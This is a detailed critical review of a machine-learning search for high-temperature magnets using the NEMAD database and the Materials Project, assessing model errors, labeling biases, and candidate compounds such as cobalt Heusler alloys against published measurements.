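All three R² values rose with balancing, but the average errors hardly changed, and for the forest and the networks they rose slightly. This happened because the test compounds changed along with the training compounds. R² compares a model's squared errors with the spread of the measured temperatures, so the same errors produce a higher R² on a more varied test set. The XGBoost figures imply a standard deviation of about 255 K in the full test set and 281 K in the balanced one, which alone would account for roughly half of the increase in R² from 0.80 to 0.86. Mahata and Priefer saw the reverse in one of their test sets, where an unusually narrow range of temperatures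 contributed to a low R².

On the balanced set, 63% of the predictions by XGBoost and by the networks were within 50 K of the measured value, compared with 55% for the forest. The average error of 62 K therefore combines many fairly small errors with a minority of large ones, which also explains why the RMSE is so much higher than the MAE.

XGBoost was again the first version's best model for predicting Néel temperatures, with an R² of 0.85 and an MAE of 32 K. The neural networks had an R² of 0.82 and an MAE of 36 K, and the random forest had 0.76 and 44 K. About 64% of XGBoost's predictions were within 20 K. The errors were larger for antiferromagnets with high Néel temperatures because the training data contained few of them.

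The revised version, which produced the 25 candidates, has newer figures:

| | First version, XGBoost | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Curie temperature, R² | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Curie temperature, MAE | 62 K | 56 K |
| Néel temperature, R² | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Néel temperature, MAE | 32 K | 38 K |

The database had grown to two and a half times its earlier size, but the Curie temperature predictions improved only slightly and the Néel temperature predictions got worse. The two versions used different test compounds, so the Néel error may have risen because the added antiferromagnets were harder to predict, not because the model was worse. Still, the results suggest that a shortage of data was no longer the main problem, and that adding more rows of the same kind won't reduce the error much.

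These are the team's own tests on randomly chosen compounds from NEMAD, and other groups have got larger errors from stricter tests.

### Which features mattered most

In the first version, the same features ranked highest in importance for all three kinds of Curie temperature model: the proportion of iron, the combined share of magnetic elements, the share of rare earths, the average magnetic moment and the proportion of cobalt. The team describe the importance scores as correlations between a feature and the temperature. A correlation measures a relationship in the data but doesn't show how a model uses the feature.

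Two other groups examined their models' predictions more directly and got similar results. Ajaib and colleagues used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The average magnetic moment ranked first, the proportion of iron also ranked high, and the proportions of cobalt and rare earths were among the top ten. High average moments raised the predicted temperature. Mahata and Priefer shuffled one feature at a time among the test compounds and measured how far R² fell. It fell by far the most when they shuffled the proportion of iron. All three groups used NEMAD, so their results could share any bias in it, but the pattern makes physical sense. Iron and cobalt atoms couple strongly to one another, while the moments of rare-earth atoms come mainly from electrons deep inside the atom, which interact only weakly with those of neighbouring atoms.

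For Néel temperatures, the proportion of iron was again the most important feature, and oxygen was also on the list. In many antiferromagnetic oxides, the magnetic atoms interact through the oxygen atoms between them, an effect called superexchange. Itani and colleagues took oxygen's place on the list as a sign that the models had learned a real pattern.

A model can pick up such patterns without representing their cause. The "average magnetic moment" averages values for the elements, so every iron atom contributes the same amount to it, yet the iron atoms in pyrite, FeS₂, have no magnetic moment. Mahata and Priefer concluded that their separate model for coercivity was partly recognizing chemical families, such as rare-earth magnets. The Curie temperature models may work similarly, in which case they should do best on compounds that resemble familiar magnets.

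### When one formula has several structures

A model that receives only a chemical formula must give the same prediction for every crystal with that formula, even if their magnetism differs. For example, hematite and maghemite are both iron oxide, Fe₂O₃, so the model receives 40% iron and 60% oxygen for each, but their atoms are arranged differently. In hematite, the most common form, the iron moments almost cancel. It is an antiferromagnet below about 260 K and only a very weak ferromagnet from there up to 950 K. Maghemite is a strongly magnetic ferrimagnet that manufacturers have used in recording tape.

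All models of this type share this limitation. In *Interpretation of Crystal Energy Landscapes with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Zu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a formula-only network to predict other properties, and the network gives Fe₂O₃ the same formation energy whatever its structure. They used only the formula because this approach also works for hypothetical compounds whose structure is unknown and for glassy solids, which have no regular structure.

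Itani and colleagues also trained an XGBoost model with some structural information added, using the 5,176 ferromagnets for which NEMAD had both a crystal system (one of seven broad classes of crystal shape) and a space group. Its MAE was 52 K and its RMSE 89 K, compared with 62 K and 105 K for the formula-only model, but R² stayed at 0.86. Since the errors fell and R² didn't change, the temperatures in the new test set must have been less spread out, so the improvement may come from an easier set of compounds.

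Burganova and colleagues found that adding symmetry or other structural features did not measurably improve their models of Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures. They note that a formula leaves out the paths through which atoms interact and the geometry of the magnetic lattice. Broad symmetry labels add little of this information. Schoener and colleagues, however, reduced the errors considerably by using the positions of all the atoms.

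Schoener and colleagues also say the NEMAD models use crystal-system categories alongside the proportions. If the revised search included these categories, it could distinguish hematite, which is rhombohedral, from maghemite, which is cubic. It still couldn't distinguish maghemite from a third form of Fe₂O₃ that is also cubic.

Formula-only models are most valuable when the structure is unknown, but the Materials Project has a crystal structure for every compound the team screened. The first version's main models did not use these structures.

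## How 25 candidates were selected from the Materials Project

The team ran the classifier and the temperature models on Materials Project compounds that were not in NEMAD. The first version of the paper describes this search step by step. The revised version, which named the 25 candidates, used the same source and temperature thresholds, so its steps were probably similar.

### The steps of the search

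1. The team downloaded compounds that the Materials Project marks as magnetic, with their formulas, magnetic labels and stability. According to the poster by Itani and colleagues, they took only stable compounds, meaning ones that, by calculation, wouldn't lower their energy by breaking up into other compounds.
2. They removed every compound already in NEMAD.
3. They ran the classifier on the rest and kept a compound only if the result matched its Materials Project label. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.
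4. They predicted a Curie temperature for each ferromagnet and a Néel temperature for each antiferromagnet.
5. A ferromagnet became a candidate if XGBoost and the neural networks both predicted more than 500 K. An antiferromagnet needed only a prediction above 100 K from XGBoost.

In the first version, 62 ferromagnets and 19 antiferromagnets passed, or about 10% and 8% of those that reached the temperature models.

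The two-model rule for ferromagnets removes compounds for which one model makes an unusual error. It is less effective against errors that the models share. XGBoost and the neural networks were trained on the same kind of data and the same features, so a set of wrong temperatures in NEMAD could cause errors in both. The rule didn't apply to antiferromagnets. The first version's table lists nine of them as examples, and the neural networks predicted less than 100 K for four of these, including one at 53 K.

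The Materials Project labels ferrimagnets separately, but the classifier has no such class, which complicates the matching. If the team required an exact match, the search excluded every compound labeled as a ferrimagnet, even though NEMAD can count such materials as ferromagnets. That would be a loss, because some ferrimagnets are useful, including the cheap ferrite magnets on refrigerator doors.

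### What "previously unrecognized" means

Removing compounds already in NEMAD was the only test of whether a candidate was new, so Potier's description of the 25 as "previously unrecognized" can mean only that they were not in NEMAD.

A compound missing from NEMAD may already be well known to physicists. One example is MnCo₂Si, usually written Co₂MnSi, which was a candidate in the first version. *Magnetic and structural properties of Co2MnSi based Heusler compound* (2018) reports a measured Curie temperature of 1017 K and cites an earlier value of 985 K. The first version's table, published six years later, presented the compound as not yet verified by experiment.

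Co₂MnSi could have ended up among the candidates in at least two ways. It may have been missing from NEMAD, either because the team didn't have a paper with the measurement, as the database's articles came mainly from one publisher, or because GPT-4o missed it. Or it may have been in NEMAD and the removal step failed. If the team compared formulas as text, "Co₂MnSi" and "MnCo₂Si" would not have matched. XGBoost's accurate prediction of 991 K is impressive if the model was not trained on the compound, but it is very weak evidence of the model's predictive ability if Co₂MnSi was in the training data under another spelling.

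Cleaning up the formulas reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. In their search for magnets with competing interactions, Burganova and colleagues removed all of NEMAD's cleaned-up compositions from their Materials Project list and screened the remaining 67,000 or so compounds. They then searched the literature for their 20 final candidates and found relevant magnetic literature for 11. Other researchers had already measured three of these and found the competing interactions that the models predicted. For Ba(Cr₅S₈)₂, the predicted Néel temperature was 56 K and the measured one was 63 K.

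The paper treats the three known magnets as support for its method, which is reasonable. A known compound is not a new discovery, but its published measurements can be used to test the prediction. Searching the literature for 25 formulas takes much less work than making even one of the compounds, so it should come first.

### What a Materials Project label records

The matching step is only as reliable as the magnetic labels it uses. Schoener and colleagues point out that the Materials Project tells users not to take its calculated magnetic order as a prediction of the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy. Its documentation on magnetism calls the label for most materials a "description" of the calculated order and "not a prediction" of the true one.

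The calculations start from a ferromagnetic state by default. The program then adjusts the electrons in small steps until further small changes no longer lower the energy. The magnetic moments can shrink or disappear along the way, but reversing half of them is much harder because the intermediate states usually have higher energy. A calculation can therefore end in a ferromagnetic state even when an antiferromagnetic state would have lower energy. Checking this requires calculating the antiferromagnetic state separately and comparing the two energies.

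The default has a large effect on the database. *AI-Assisted Identification of Magnetic Orders and Skyrmions* (Yang, Huerta and Wu, 2026) retrieved 74,947 materials labeled ferromagnetic, 16,759 ferrimagnetic and only 3,512 antiferromagnetic, or about 21 ferromagnets for every antiferromagnet. In the first version of NEMAD, which drew on experiments, the ratio was about two to one. *Crystal symmetry predicts unconventional magnetism* (2026) describes another large search that began with ferromagnetic and antiferromagnetic entries from the Materials Project, but used their crystal structures and ignored the calculated arrangements of their magnetic moments.

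About 5,000 magnetic oxides are an exception, according to a Materials Project developer on the forum thread *Magnetic Ordering Search*. For these, the Materials Project calculated the energies of a range of possible magnetic arrangements and compared them, so the label is a real prediction. The developer said that anyone who had trained a classifier on the other labels was probably "in error", though it was "an easy mistake to make". The New Hampshire team avoided that mistake because their examples of ferromagnets and antiferromagnets came from experiments, but they used the labels to filter the candidates.

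The systematic search of oxides is unlikely to have covered most of the ferromagnetic candidates, since only two of the 22 ferromagnets in the first version's table contain oxygen. Eight of the nine antiferromagnets do. An antiferromagnetic label is also generally better evidence than a ferromagnetic one, because it means either that the moments flipped on their own during the calculation or that someone tried an antiferromagnetic arrangement and found that it had lower energy.

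Even for a single calculation, a material's magnetic label can depend on the cutoffs the database uses. Yang and colleagues re-examined the calculated moments of individual atoms in 13,566 materials labeled antiferromagnetic or ferrimagnetic. They ignored very small moments and tested 15 combinations of cutoffs. About a quarter of the materials came out as ferromagnetic, non-magnetic or too sensitive to the cutoffs to classify.

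Fahmy (2025), in *Learning Magnetic Order Classification from Large-Scale Materials Databases*, looked for compounds that the Materials Project wrongly labels as ferromagnets. Fahmy trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on experimentally determined structures to predict the propagation vector, which describes how the magnetic pattern changes from one repeating unit of the crystal to the next. In a simple ferromagnet the vector is zero, because the pattern is the same in every unit. Both models predicted a nonzero vector for 7,843 of the compounds labeled as ferromagnets. Of these, 1,003 contain no magnetic element, and their labels come from tiny moments left over in the calculation. The other 6,840 are probably mislabeled.

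Fahmy then searched the literature for a random 100 of the 7,843:

| What Fahmy found | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as ferromagnetic | 0 |
| Measured, and not ferromagnetic | 4 |
| Probably not ferromagnetic, judging by similar compounds | 22 |
| No magnetic elements | 16 |
| Could plausibly be ferromagnetic | 5 |
| No published magnetic measurements | 53 |

From this, Fahmy estimates that at most about 5% of the flagged compounds are really ferromagnets. That estimate counts all 53 compounds without measurements as correctly flagged. Of the 47 with some evidence, five (11%) are doubtful. Either way, the audit strongly suggests that thousands of the labels are wrong. Fahmy's method probably misses other wrong labels, because many antiferromagnets repeat the same pattern in every unit and so have a vector of zero.

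### How much the agreement adds

Using both the classifier's label and the Materials Project's was a good choice because their errors should have largely different causes. The classifier was trained on experimental data and used only the chemical formula, while the Materials Project label comes from a quantum calculation on a full crystal structure. Two imperfect labels can be much better than one if they tend to be wrong about different compounds.

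But agreement between the two labels is informative only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose a search starts with 500 true ferromagnets and 500 true antiferromagnets, and the classifier labels 450 of the ferromagnets and 125 of the antiferromagnets as ferromagnetic. Ferromagnets then make up 78% of the selected compounds. Suppose also that, because of the default starting point, the Materials Project labels 96% of true ferromagnets and 80% of true antiferromagnets as ferromagnetic. If the errors are independent, requiring both labels leaves 432 ferromagnets and 100 antiferromagnets, which raises the share of ferromagnets only to 81%.

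These percentages are invented, but they show why a label that most magnetic compounds receive is a weak second check. If the label came from a systematic search that mislabeled only 4% of antiferromagnets as ferromagnetic, five antiferromagnets would remain and the share would be 99%. That error rate is realistic for some materials. The database's developers tested their systematic search on 64 magnetic materials, chosen to exclude simple ferromagnets, and it correctly found a non-ferromagnetic ground state for 95% of them.

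The ordinary label is more useful for separating magnetic compounds from non-magnetic ones. If a compound's moments are still substantial at the end of the calculation, that is some evidence that the real compound has moments. The classifier can reject compounds whose labels come from numerical noise.

The number of compounds that passed the matching step also suggests that the selection depended mostly on the classifier. The main text of the first version doesn't say how many compounds entered this step. If ferromagnetic labels outnumbered antiferromagnetic ones by the 21 to 1 that Yang and colleagues found, the 237 antiferromagnets that passed imply roughly 5,000 or more compounds labeled ferromagnetic. The classifier accepted only 602 of these, or about 12%. The ratio among stable compounds in 2024 may have been quite different, but even at 10 to 1, the classifier would have rejected about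 three-quarters of the compounds labeled ferromagnetic.

The classifier may have rejected so many compounds because it was correcting the bias in the database. Or it may have learned to recognize Materials Project compounds and rejected many real magnets too. In that case, the search would miss good compounds, but the ones it kept wouldn't necessarily be worse.

More calculations could improve the labels of the 25 candidates. In *Catalogue of Collinear Magnetic Structures in Stoichiometric Materials*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used symmetry to list the most likely arrangements of parallel and opposite moments in 72,075 crystal structures. They found no more than eight for 92% of the structures. If the candidates are typical, about 200 DFT calculations would be enough to compare their likely arrangements.

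The results still wouldn't be certain. Huang and colleagues calculated the lowest-energy magnetic arrangement for 7,824 magnets. Experiments had determined the arrangement in 137 of them, and the calculations matched for only 77, or 56%. This test is stricter than the NEMAD search requires, because it counts two different antiferromagnetic arrangements as a mismatch. But the basic type of magnetism can be uncertain too. For one compound of sodium, vanadium and selenium, their calculations gave a ferromagnet without an extra correction for the repulsion between electrons, and an antiferromagnet with a correction of 2 or 3 electronvolts.

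### From 62 candidates to 25

The revised version lists 25 ferromagnetic candidates instead of 62, and 13 antiferromagnetic ones instead of 19. It therefore omits at least 37 of the original ferromagnetic candidates and 6 of the original antiferromagnetic ones, and more if the new lists include any new compounds. Its abstract doesn't explain the change.

The simplest explanation is that NEMAD grew, so the removal step would have excluded more compounds. The looser entry rule that Mahata and Priefer describe could have excluded still more by admitting compounds with no reported Curie temperature to the database. The search would then treat these compounds as already known, even if nobody had measured their Curie temperatures, which the models were meant to predict.

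Retraining the models also changed their predictions. This probably had little effect at the 500 K threshold for the 22 ferromagnets in the first version's table, because XGBoost and the networks both predicted at least 609 K for each. The other 40 may have been closer to the threshold. A retrained classifier could have removed any of the 62 at the matching step, whatever its predicted temperature.

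The team may also have changed the criteria. Requiring the random forest to predict more than 500 K as well would not have removed any of the 22, since its lowest prediction for them was 516 K. The first version's rule had no safety margin, so a compound with two predictions of 501 K would have passed despite average errors of more than 60 K. Adding a margin can shorten a list considerably. Burganova and colleagues trained ten models for each temperature and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. Depending on how much uncertainty they allowed, they had 17, 36 or 70 candidates before the final exclusions.

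Finally, the Materials Project keeps adding and recalculating compounds, so some labels or stability values may have changed between the two searches.

The shorter list therefore doesn't mean that the models got worse. If it shrank mainly because NEMAD grew, some of the 62 compounds would have left the list because newly added papers report their Curie temperatures. Those measurements may provide a useful test of the first version's models, since the team could compare them with predictions the models made without that data.

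## What kinds of compounds the screen picked out

The abstract of the revised preprint does not name the 25 candidates, but the first version listed 22 of its 62 ferromagnetic candidates as examples, which show the kind of compound the method selects. Some of these 22 may also be among the 25, but the 25 came from retrained models, so the final list may not share the strengths and faults of the earlier examples.

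For ten of the examples, the models of Itani and colleagues predicted these Curie temperatures:

| Family | Compound, as printed | Neural networks (K) | XGBoost (K) | Random forest (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-based Heusler | MnCo₂Si | 823 | 991 | 662 |
| | MnCo₂Ge | 767 | 900 | 803 |
| | MnCo₂Sn | 802 | 798 | 767 |
| | AlFeCo₂ | 912 | 928 | 907 |
| Iron nitrides and carbides | Fe₃RhN | 677 | 689 | 625 |
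| | Fe₃PdN | 646 | 673 | 622 |
| | AlFe₃C | 697 | 784 | 669 |
| Oxides | Ba(FeO₂)₂ | 660 | 659 | 658 |
| | Sr₆(CoO₃)₅ | 642 | 746 | 620 |
| Phosphide | Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ | 734 | 655 | 643 |

Fourteen of the 22 have the formula of a cobalt-based Heusler compound or a close variant. The first four in the table, usually written as Co₂MnSi, Co₂MnGe, Co₂MnSn and Co₂FeAl, are well-known ferromagnets.

### Cobalt-based Heusler compounds

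In 1903 the German mining engineer Friedrich Heusler studied Cu₂MnAl, which is ferromagnetic although copper, manganese and aluminium are not. According to *New Heusler compounds in Ni-Mn-In and Ni-Mn-Sn alloys*, more than 1,500 Heusler and closely related "half-Heusler" compounds are now known. A full Heusler compound has the formula X₂YZ, where X and Y are usually transition metals and Z is a main-group element such as aluminium, silicon or tin.

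In Co₂MnSi, cobalt atoms sit at the corners of stacked small cubes, and the centres of the cubes hold manganese and silicon alternately. Each cobalt atom therefore has four manganese and four silicon neighbours. *Structural chemistry of intermetallic compounds for active site design in heterogeneous catalysis* describes the same structure as four interpenetrating face-centred cubic lattices. Real crystals are less ordered, and neutron measurements in *Magnetic and structural properties of Co2MnSi based Heusler compound* showed manganese in about 6.5% of the cobalt positions and cobalt in about 7.6% of the manganese positions. X-rays would have missed this because they hardly distinguish manganese from cobalt.

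The same experiments show that Co₂MnSi is a ferromagnet. The neutron pattern fitted parallel moments, and the magnetization was almost the same at room temperature as at 4 K. To find the Curie temperature, the researchers measured the length of a 33 mm crystal as they heated it. The rate of expansion peaked sharply at 1017 K, where the magnetic order disappeared.

Ten of the 22 examples have a plain Co₂YZ formula. A table of published Curie temperatures in *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework* (2018) includes eight of them:

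| Compound | Measured (K) | Neural networks (K) | XGBoost (K) | Random forest (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂FeAl | 1000 | 912 | 928 | 907 |
| Co₂MnSi | 985 | 823 | 991 | 662 |
| Co₂MnGe | 905 | 767 | 900 | 803 |
| Co₂MnSn | 829 | 802 | 798 | 767 |
| Co₂MnAl | 693–697 | 805 | 757 | 700 |
| Co₂MnGa | 694 | 740 | 668 | 648 |
| Co₂NbAl | 383 | 770 | 609 | 605 |
| Co₂TaAl | 260 | 729 | 609 | 516 |

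For the six compounds that contain manganese or iron, all three models correctly predicted Curie temperatures above 500 K. XGBoost's average error for these six was about 33 K, roughly half its average on the team's own test set. But the predictions for the niobium and tantalum compounds were far off. Co₂TaAl has a measured Curie temperature of 260 K, and even the lowest prediction was almost twice that. Across all eight compounds, XGBoost's average error was 97 K.

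The models may have given too much weight to cobalt, which makes up half the atoms in all eight compounds. That share alone is a poor guide to the Curie temperature. The 2018 table lists 26 different cobalt-based Heusler compounds, and only eight have Curie temperatures above 500 K. Those eight are also the only ones that contain manganese or iron. XGBoost also gave exactly the same prediction for the niobium and tantalum compounds, which suggests that it did not distinguish between the two elements.

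### A simpler rule for the same compounds

Physicists already had a way to estimate these temperatures. In cobalt-based Heusler compounds, the Curie temperature rises roughly in a straight line with the magnetic moment, as *Geometric, electronic, and magnetic structure of Co2FeSi* reports. *Competition of L21 and XA Ordering in Fe2CoAl Heusler Alloy* (2019) gives the line, which it credits to Wurmehl and colleagues, as

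T = 23 + 181 M

where T is in kelvins and M is the moment of one formula unit in Bohr magnetons, a unit about equal to the moment of a single electron.

The moment can often be estimated from the formula. In many of these compounds, exactly 12 of the outer electrons have moments pointing one way, and the rest point the other way. If there are N outer electrons in total, the difference is

M = (N − 12) − 12 = N − 24

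Co₂MnSi has 29 outer electrons (9 from each cobalt atom, 7 from manganese and 4 from silicon), which gives a moment of 5 and a Curie temperature of 928 K. Co₂NbAl has 26, so its moment should be 2 and its Curie temperature 385 K, close to the measured 383 K.

This rule has an average error of about 60 K across all eight compounds, compared with XGBoost's 97 K, and puts every one on the correct side of 500 K. The comparison is somewhat unfair to XGBoost, because Wurmehl and colleagues fitted their line to known Heusler compounds, probably including some of these eight, and it doesn't work for oxides or nitrides. But they fitted it to compounds based on lighter transition metals, so the niobium and tantalum compounds were a fair test. The rule's estimate for Co₂TaAl, 385 K, is 125 K too high because the compound's measured moment is only 0.75.

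The inputs to the New Hampshire models included enough information to reproduce this rule. One input was the average periodic-table column of a compound's elements, which rises with the number of outer electrons among these eight compounds. But the models were trained on thousands of unrelated materials, and they apparently didn't learn a relationship that holds in this one family.

VFeCoGe, a variant with four different elements, has 26 outer electrons, the same as Co₂NbAl. If it follows the same trend, its Curie temperature should be well below the predicted 609 to 729 K. For Co₂FeGe and Co₂MnSb, the two plain Co₂YZ candidates missing from the 2018 table, the rule gives 1109 K. That is not far above the models' 999 to 1068 K for Co₂FeGe, but the models predicted only 617 to 691 K for Co₂MnSb, so at least one of the two methods must be badly wrong there.

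Three of the remaining candidates are mixtures of known Heusler compounds. Mn₂GaCo₄Ge, for example, has the composition of equal parts Co₂MnGa and Co₂MnGe. The measured Curie temperatures of those two compounds average 800 K, and the predictions for the mixture were 658 to 804 K. The other two candidates combine Co₂FeGa and Co₂FeSi, which both have Curie temperatures of around 1100 K or more, and all the predictions for these mixtures were above 1000 K. The predictions are plausible, but the candidates are intermediate versions of familiar magnets.

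LiFeRh₂ also has a 2:1:1 formula, but its closest measured relatives offer less support for its predicted Curie temperature. The models predicted 577 to 690 K, while the four compounds of rhodium and manganese listed in the 2018 work (Rh₂MnGe, Rh₂MnSn, Rh₂MnPb and Rh₂MnAl) all have Curie temperatures below 500 K. LiFeRh₂ contains iron instead of manganese, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

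### Nitrides, carbides and a phosphide

Fe₃RhN and Fe₃PdN have the composition of the iron nitride Fe₄N with rhodium or palladium in place of one iron atom in four. Fe₄N has a cubic structure related to that of the mineral perovskite, according to *Exchange interactions and Curie temperatures of the tetrametal nitrides* (2016). *Embedded magnetic phases in (Ga,Fe)N* (2010) gives Curie temperatures of 750 K for Fe₄N and 575 K for Fe₃N. The predictions for the two compounds, 622 to 689 K, fall between these values, which is reasonable. Replacing iron should weaken the magnetism somewhat, but rhodium and palladium atoms readily take on a magnetic moment from their neighbours, so they may weaken it less than a metal such as aluminium would.

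The prediction for AlFe₃C is harder to believe. *Magnetic hardness of hexagonal and orthorhombic Fe3C, Co3C, (Fe-Co)3C, and their alloys* (2024) cites measured Curie temperatures of 481 and 483 K for the iron carbide Fe₃C. AlFe₃C contains a smaller share of iron, and aluminium isn't magnetic, yet the models predicted 669 to 784 K. A different crystal structure could explain the higher prediction, since small changes matter a great deal in these compounds. For example, replacing the carbon in Fe₃C with boron raises the Curie temperature from 481 to 824 K without changing the share of iron.

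A single measurement might not settle such a case. Four published Curie temperatures for the cobalt carbide Co₃C range from 498 to 650 K, and the lowest would narrowly fail a 500 K screen.

Iron makes up 57% of the atoms in Li₂Fe₁₂P₇, which probably explains its high predicted Curie temperature of 643 to 734 K. That prediction may be too high, because the simpler phosphide Fe₂P has more iron per phosphorus atom but loses its ferromagnetism at about 217 K.

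### Oxides

Sr₆(CoO₃)₅, usually written Sr₆Co₅O₁₅, is the clearest failure among the examples. The models predicted a ferromagnet with a Curie temperature of 620 to 746 K. Botana, Botta and colleagues (2010, *Sr6Co5O15*) had already made the compound and found an antiferromagnet with a Néel temperature of 32 K. They cite another group's value of about 70 K, which is also far below the prediction. Their sample contained slightly less cobalt than the ideal formula and about 2% of another cobalt oxide, but these small flaws are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 500 K.

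The compound's structure suggests why a formula was such a poor guide. Its cobalt atoms form long, well-separated chains with a repeating unit of five atoms. Botana and colleagues calculated that two of the five have almost no magnetic moment. Of the three that do, two are neighbours that couple strongly and align in parallel. Their coupling to the third passes through a nearly non-magnetic atom, is about 40 times weaker, and favours opposite moments. The models' inputs gave every cobalt atom the same moment and contained nothing about chains.

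Sr₆Co₅O₁₅ also shows how the search's check on magnetic type could fail. It reached the temperature models because the classifier and the Materials Project both labeled it a ferromagnet. Botana and colleagues calculated the energies of several magnetic arrangements and found that an antiferromagnetic one was lower than the ferromagnetic one. Comparing the two states with DFT before the compound entered the list could have caught the mistake.

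For Ba(FeO₂)₂, or BaFe₂O₄, the three predictions are within 2 K of each other, at 658 to 660 K. They could still share an error, and all three are based on the assumption that the compound is a ferromagnet. Superexchange tends to make neighboring moments in iron oxides point in opposite directions, so BaFe₂O₄ is more likely to be an antiferromagnet or, like the related barium ferrite (BaFe₁₂O₁₉) used in cheap magnets, a ferrimagnet.

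### What the known compounds say about the method

At least nine of the 22 examples had measured magnetic properties in the literature before the first version appeared. Six of these are ferromagnets with Curie temperatures above 500 K, two are ferromagnets with much lower Curie temperatures, and one is an antiferromagnet. Six successes in nine is encouraging for a quick screen, but all six are cobalt-based Heusler compounds containing manganese or iron. That family is heavily studied, so the rate for less familiar compounds could be quite different.

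The six successes count as predictions only if the models had not trained on the same compounds with their formulas written differently. The random forest's errors are some evidence that it had not. If each tree's random sample was drawn in the standard way, any given training compound would be in the samples of about 63% of the trees. Those trees could keep dividing the data down to single compounds, so they should have returned the compound's recorded temperature, or something very close. If the forest had trained on Co₂MnSi at 985 K, the other 37% of the trees would have had to average about 110 K to bring the prediction down to 662 K. That is very unlikely, because the compounds most similar to Co₂MnSi have Curie temperatures above 800 K.

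The same calculation for Co₂NbAl and Co₂TaAl would require the other trees to average more than 950 K. So the forest probably wasn't trained on any of these three compounds at their measured temperatures. If XGBoost used the same training set, its 991 K for Co₂MnSi was a real and very good prediction. The other five compounds may or may not have been in the training set, because the forest's predictions for them are close enough to the measured values to fit either case.

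Even a real prediction may have been fairly easy. Researchers often publish series of Heusler alloys in which one element gradually replaces another. If NEMAD included some alloys from such a series, XGBoost only had to interpolate between them, which is useful but easier than predicting the Curie temperature of a compound unlike any in the data.

None of the six successes is a newly discovered magnet. The nine antiferromagnetic examples also include at least one familiar formula, TiFeO₃, which is ilmenite, the main ore of titanium.

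An earlier search for Heusler magnets provided a stronger test, because its predictions came before anyone had a sample. A team led by Stefano Sanvito, Stefano Curtarolo and Michael Coey, whose work appears in *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework*, used DFT to look for stable compounds that nobody had made. They estimated Curie temperatures with a simple statistical model fitted to about 40 known Heusler magnets. The model predicted 940 K for Co₂MnTi, and the team then made the compound and measured 938 K. The close match was partly luck, since the model's typical error was about 50 K. Of the three other compounds the team tried to make, one formed but was an antiferromagnet, and two broke up into simpler compounds.

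### Scarce and expensive elements

None of the 22 examples contains rare earths, the group of elements that includes the neodymium in the strongest commercial magnets. China dominates the supply of rare earths, and Aafreen's article for Electronics For You presented the work as a way to reduce reliance on them. Itani and colleagues also named "more abundant elements" as a goal in the introduction to the first version, but the search they described did not consider abundance or price.

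Sixteen of the 22 compounds contain cobalt, two contain rhodium and one contains palladium. A search for high Curie temperatures will favour cobalt, which has the highest Curie temperature of any element. But cobalt is much more expensive than iron. Most of it is mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and battery makers compete for it. Co₂MnSi is about 59% cobalt by weight. Manufacturers sell magnets with even more cobalt, such as those made of the samarium compound SmCo₅, but mainly for uses where heat resistance justifies the price.

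Rhodium and palladium are precious metals that carmakers use in gram quantities in catalytic converters. Rhodium makes up about 36% of the weight of Fe₃RhN and 77% of LiFeRh₂. Neodymium makes up about 27% of Nd₂Fe₁₄B and costs far less per kilogram. Both rhodium compounds would be too expensive to replace neodymium magnets in cars or wind turbines, however well they performed.

Because rhodium is scarce, Fe₃RhN also lacks the main economic advantage of iron nitrides. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) explains that researchers are interested in another nitride, Fe₁₆N₂, because it combines very high magnetization with abundant elements. Fe₁₆N₂ has an estimated Curie temperature of about 813 K, higher than any of the predictions for Fe₃RhN or Fe₃PdN.

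Seven of the 22 compounds contain gallium or germanium. Producers obtain both mostly as by-products of refining other metals, so they can't easily raise output when demand grows. China is the leading producer of both, so a magnet that replaced neodymium with gallium would still depend on China.

Only AlFe₃C, BaFe₂O₄ and Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ contain no cobalt, rhodium or palladium. They consist almost entirely of cheap elements, and lithium makes up less than 2% of Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ by weight. If their predicted temperatures were right, these three would be the most attractive of the 22 on cost. But their predictions are among the hardest to believe, and in all the best-supported candidates, at least half the atoms are cobalt.

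## How far the predicted temperatures can be trusted

The revised version's Curie temperature predictions have an average error of 56 K, but the error for an individual compound may be larger. In the team's earlier tests, most errors were smaller than the average and a few were several times larger. Whether an error matters for a candidate depends mostly on how far above 500 K its prediction is.

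### Predictions of 520 K and 900 K

In the first version, the team fitted an exponential curve to the sizes of the errors. On such a curve, small errors are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. If the revised version's errors follow one with an average of 56 K, half of them are below 39 K and one in twenty is above 168 K. If the models also overestimate as often as they underestimate, a ferromagnet with a predicted Curie temperature of T has the following chance of really being below 500 K:

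chance = ½ × e^(−(T − 500)/56)

By this estimate, about 35% of candidates with a predicted temperature of 520 K would fail, compared with 0.04% of those predicted at 900 K.

The figure for 900 K is too optimistic because very large errors are more common than the curve implies. In the first version, XGBoost's average error was 62 K. An exponential curve with that average would put 55% of the predictions within 50 K and give a root mean square error of 88 K, but the actual figures were 63% and 105 K. A wrongly extracted temperature or an unusual crystal structure can easily cause an error of several hundred kelvins.

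Mahata and Priefer estimated the uncertainty without assuming a curve. They trained models on their selection from NEMAD and used the errors for compositions outside the training data to work out how wide a range around each prediction would have to be to contain 90% of the true values. For their final Curie temperature model, the range extended 277 K on either side. The range for a prediction of 520 K would then be 243 to 797 K (−30 to 524 °C), and the range for 900 K would be 623 to 1,177 K. Their average error was about twice the New Hampshire team's, so these ranges are probably too wide for the 25 candidates. Even so, the whole range for 900 K is above the threshold, while almost half of the range for 520 K is below it.

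Searches for stable crystals have the same problem. In *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) found that models with small average errors could still wrongly accept many unstable crystals if the predictions lay close to the cutoff. They warn that average errors and R² can give "a false sense of security", and recommend judging a model by the decisions it leads to. For NEMAD, the relevant figure would be the share of test compounds predicted above 500 K that have actual Curie temperatures above 500 K. The first version's main text doesn't give this figure, although the team could calculate it from existing test results.

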